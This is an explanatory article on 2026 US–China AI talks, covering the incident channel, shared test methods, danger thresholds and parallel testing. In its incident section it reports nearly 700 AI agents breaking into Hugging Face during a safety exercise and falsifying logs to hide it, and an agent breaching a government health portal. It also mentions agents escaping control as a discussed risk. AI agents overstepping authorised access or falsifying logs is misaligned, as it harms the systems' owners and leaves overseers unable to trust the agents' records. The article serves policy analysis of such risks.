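The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Before the summit that followed, Bessent said the two sides had discussed the risks of AI agents escaping control and of cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

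On September 25, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the dialogue's name, which is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House's statement and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese State Council's. They also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by" November and the State Council "in" November.

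The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry told reporters that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Sina, but it kept using the term "artificial intelligence". Two days later, the ministry said it was ready to keep talking to Washington, while insisting that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua).

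The leaders differed on substance too. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which suggests that some action would be needed.

Bessent was more specific on November 10. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing cooperation on the tests themselves. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) translated "best practices" with a word that can also mean norms or standards. The difference could matter because a country can ignore a best practice more easily than a standard.

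Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both favored at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

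Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

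The promised exchange was separate from the Shenzhen meeting. The two sides had set it for November 27, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN. In a November 24 opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

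It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet. Ten days before the planned exchange, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What the two governments could share

Some test methods are safe to share because both sides already have them. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, used Inspect, UK AISI's free program for running evaluations, for part of its 2025 study. The two governments could also exchange rules for how many attempts to give a model, how to report uncertainty and how to describe a simulated network's defenses. Shared rules would make scores easier to compare without making any model more capable.

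Testers also use the word "method" for tools that help a model hack better, but sharing those tools would give the recipient a better attacker. The governments would have to keep them to themselves and accept that their scores might differ as a result.

They could find out how much this matters by testing the same open-weight model on the same harmless programming tasks. Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab each ran 200 tasks, and the model solved 60% for CAISI but 45% for the lab. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 300 comparisons, so the testers would know their setups differed. Neither would have shown the other an attack or an unreleased model. World Internet Conference calls for this kind of comparable evidence, which people who didn't produce it can review.

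Incident notices could also keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, Beijing might trace the intrusion to American computers and suspect the NSA. Washington could promptly explain that a company's test had gone wrong, identify the computers involved and confirm that the company had stopped the agents. The notice should leave out how the agents got in until the flaw is repaired, because the other side could use that information to attack other hospitals.

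VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that unauthorized access by an agent would be a likely reason to send a notice through the planned US–China channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

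A government can't tell another about an incident it doesn't know about, and even the company involved may find out late. OpenAI says it discovered only on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack of July 11–13. Triolo therefore thinks each country first needs a rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The US government was still considering such a rule in October. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 other countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

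A government that receives a notice must also decide whether to believe it, because a spy agency could disguise a deliberate attack as a company's accident. The government could check the details against its own records and watch whether the activity stopped, but it might never be certain. Notices are likely to be most convincing when the attack gained the sender nothing.

Agreeing on danger levels would take longer. The two governments could describe in words an ability that worries them both, such as taking over a defended company network without human help. Each could then test for it in secret with its own tasks. This would keep the NSA's pass mark secret. The description would reveal a little about what each government fears, but OpenAI and Shanghai AI Lab already publish similar ones.

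The difficulty starts if models that cross a level have to stay unreleased, because each side would then want proof that the other was complying. CAISI could check a Chinese open-weight model by downloading it, but Chinese testers couldn't do the same with a closed American one. Beijing would probably want something in return for this US advantage, which Washington would lose anyway if Beijing restricted the release of Chinese models abroad.

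Neither government should share attack tasks, weapons data or unreleased models with the other. A realistic attack task may contain a working way to break into software that people still use, the answer key to a weapons test is itself weapons data, and an unreleased model would be the most valuable thing either side could hand over. The exchanges described above don't require any of these.

### Rivalry and shared exposure

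The case against joint testing is strong if it means American and Chinese officials examining the same advanced model together. Trump doesn't want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Each side could also use the other's test results to decide what to build next. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its limits on renting advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

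Hacking is a particularly awkward subject for the two governments to discuss, since they do it to each other. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and US agencies accuse China of hacking American ones. A government that learns of a new flaw in a common program has to choose between getting it fixed everywhere and keeping it secret for its own spies to use, so it won't always want to tell its rival.

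But criminals and amateurs can attack either country. Anyone can download a strong open-weight model and use it against a hospital in Chicago or Chengdu, and the attack on South Korea's banks shows that countries outside the rivalry can be victims too. The two governments can cooperate against these threats without trusting each other, as long as each believes the other also wants to avoid the same accident or attack. Bessent's list of risks in September suggests that the US government accepts at least this much.

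A shared danger is a better argument for parallel testing than for joint testing. Each government can test its own companies' models, protect its secrets, and exchange methods and warnings with the other. Biology may be the best place to begin, because an engineered disease would cross borders and neither government gains if amateurs can make one, whereas both may gain from better hacking. Testers can also use harmless tasks, as the 2025 trial did. A Chinese laboratory could run a similar trial with Chinese models and publish the success rates, which would help fill the gap in the American studies.

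Even this limited cooperation could fail. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could halt it. Officials would also be least inclined to believe messages sent through the incident channel during a crisis, when it would be most valuable. Triolo expects that a channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information they receive. The two governments could practice by discussing an incident that is already public, such as the one at Hugging Face, without revealing anything new.
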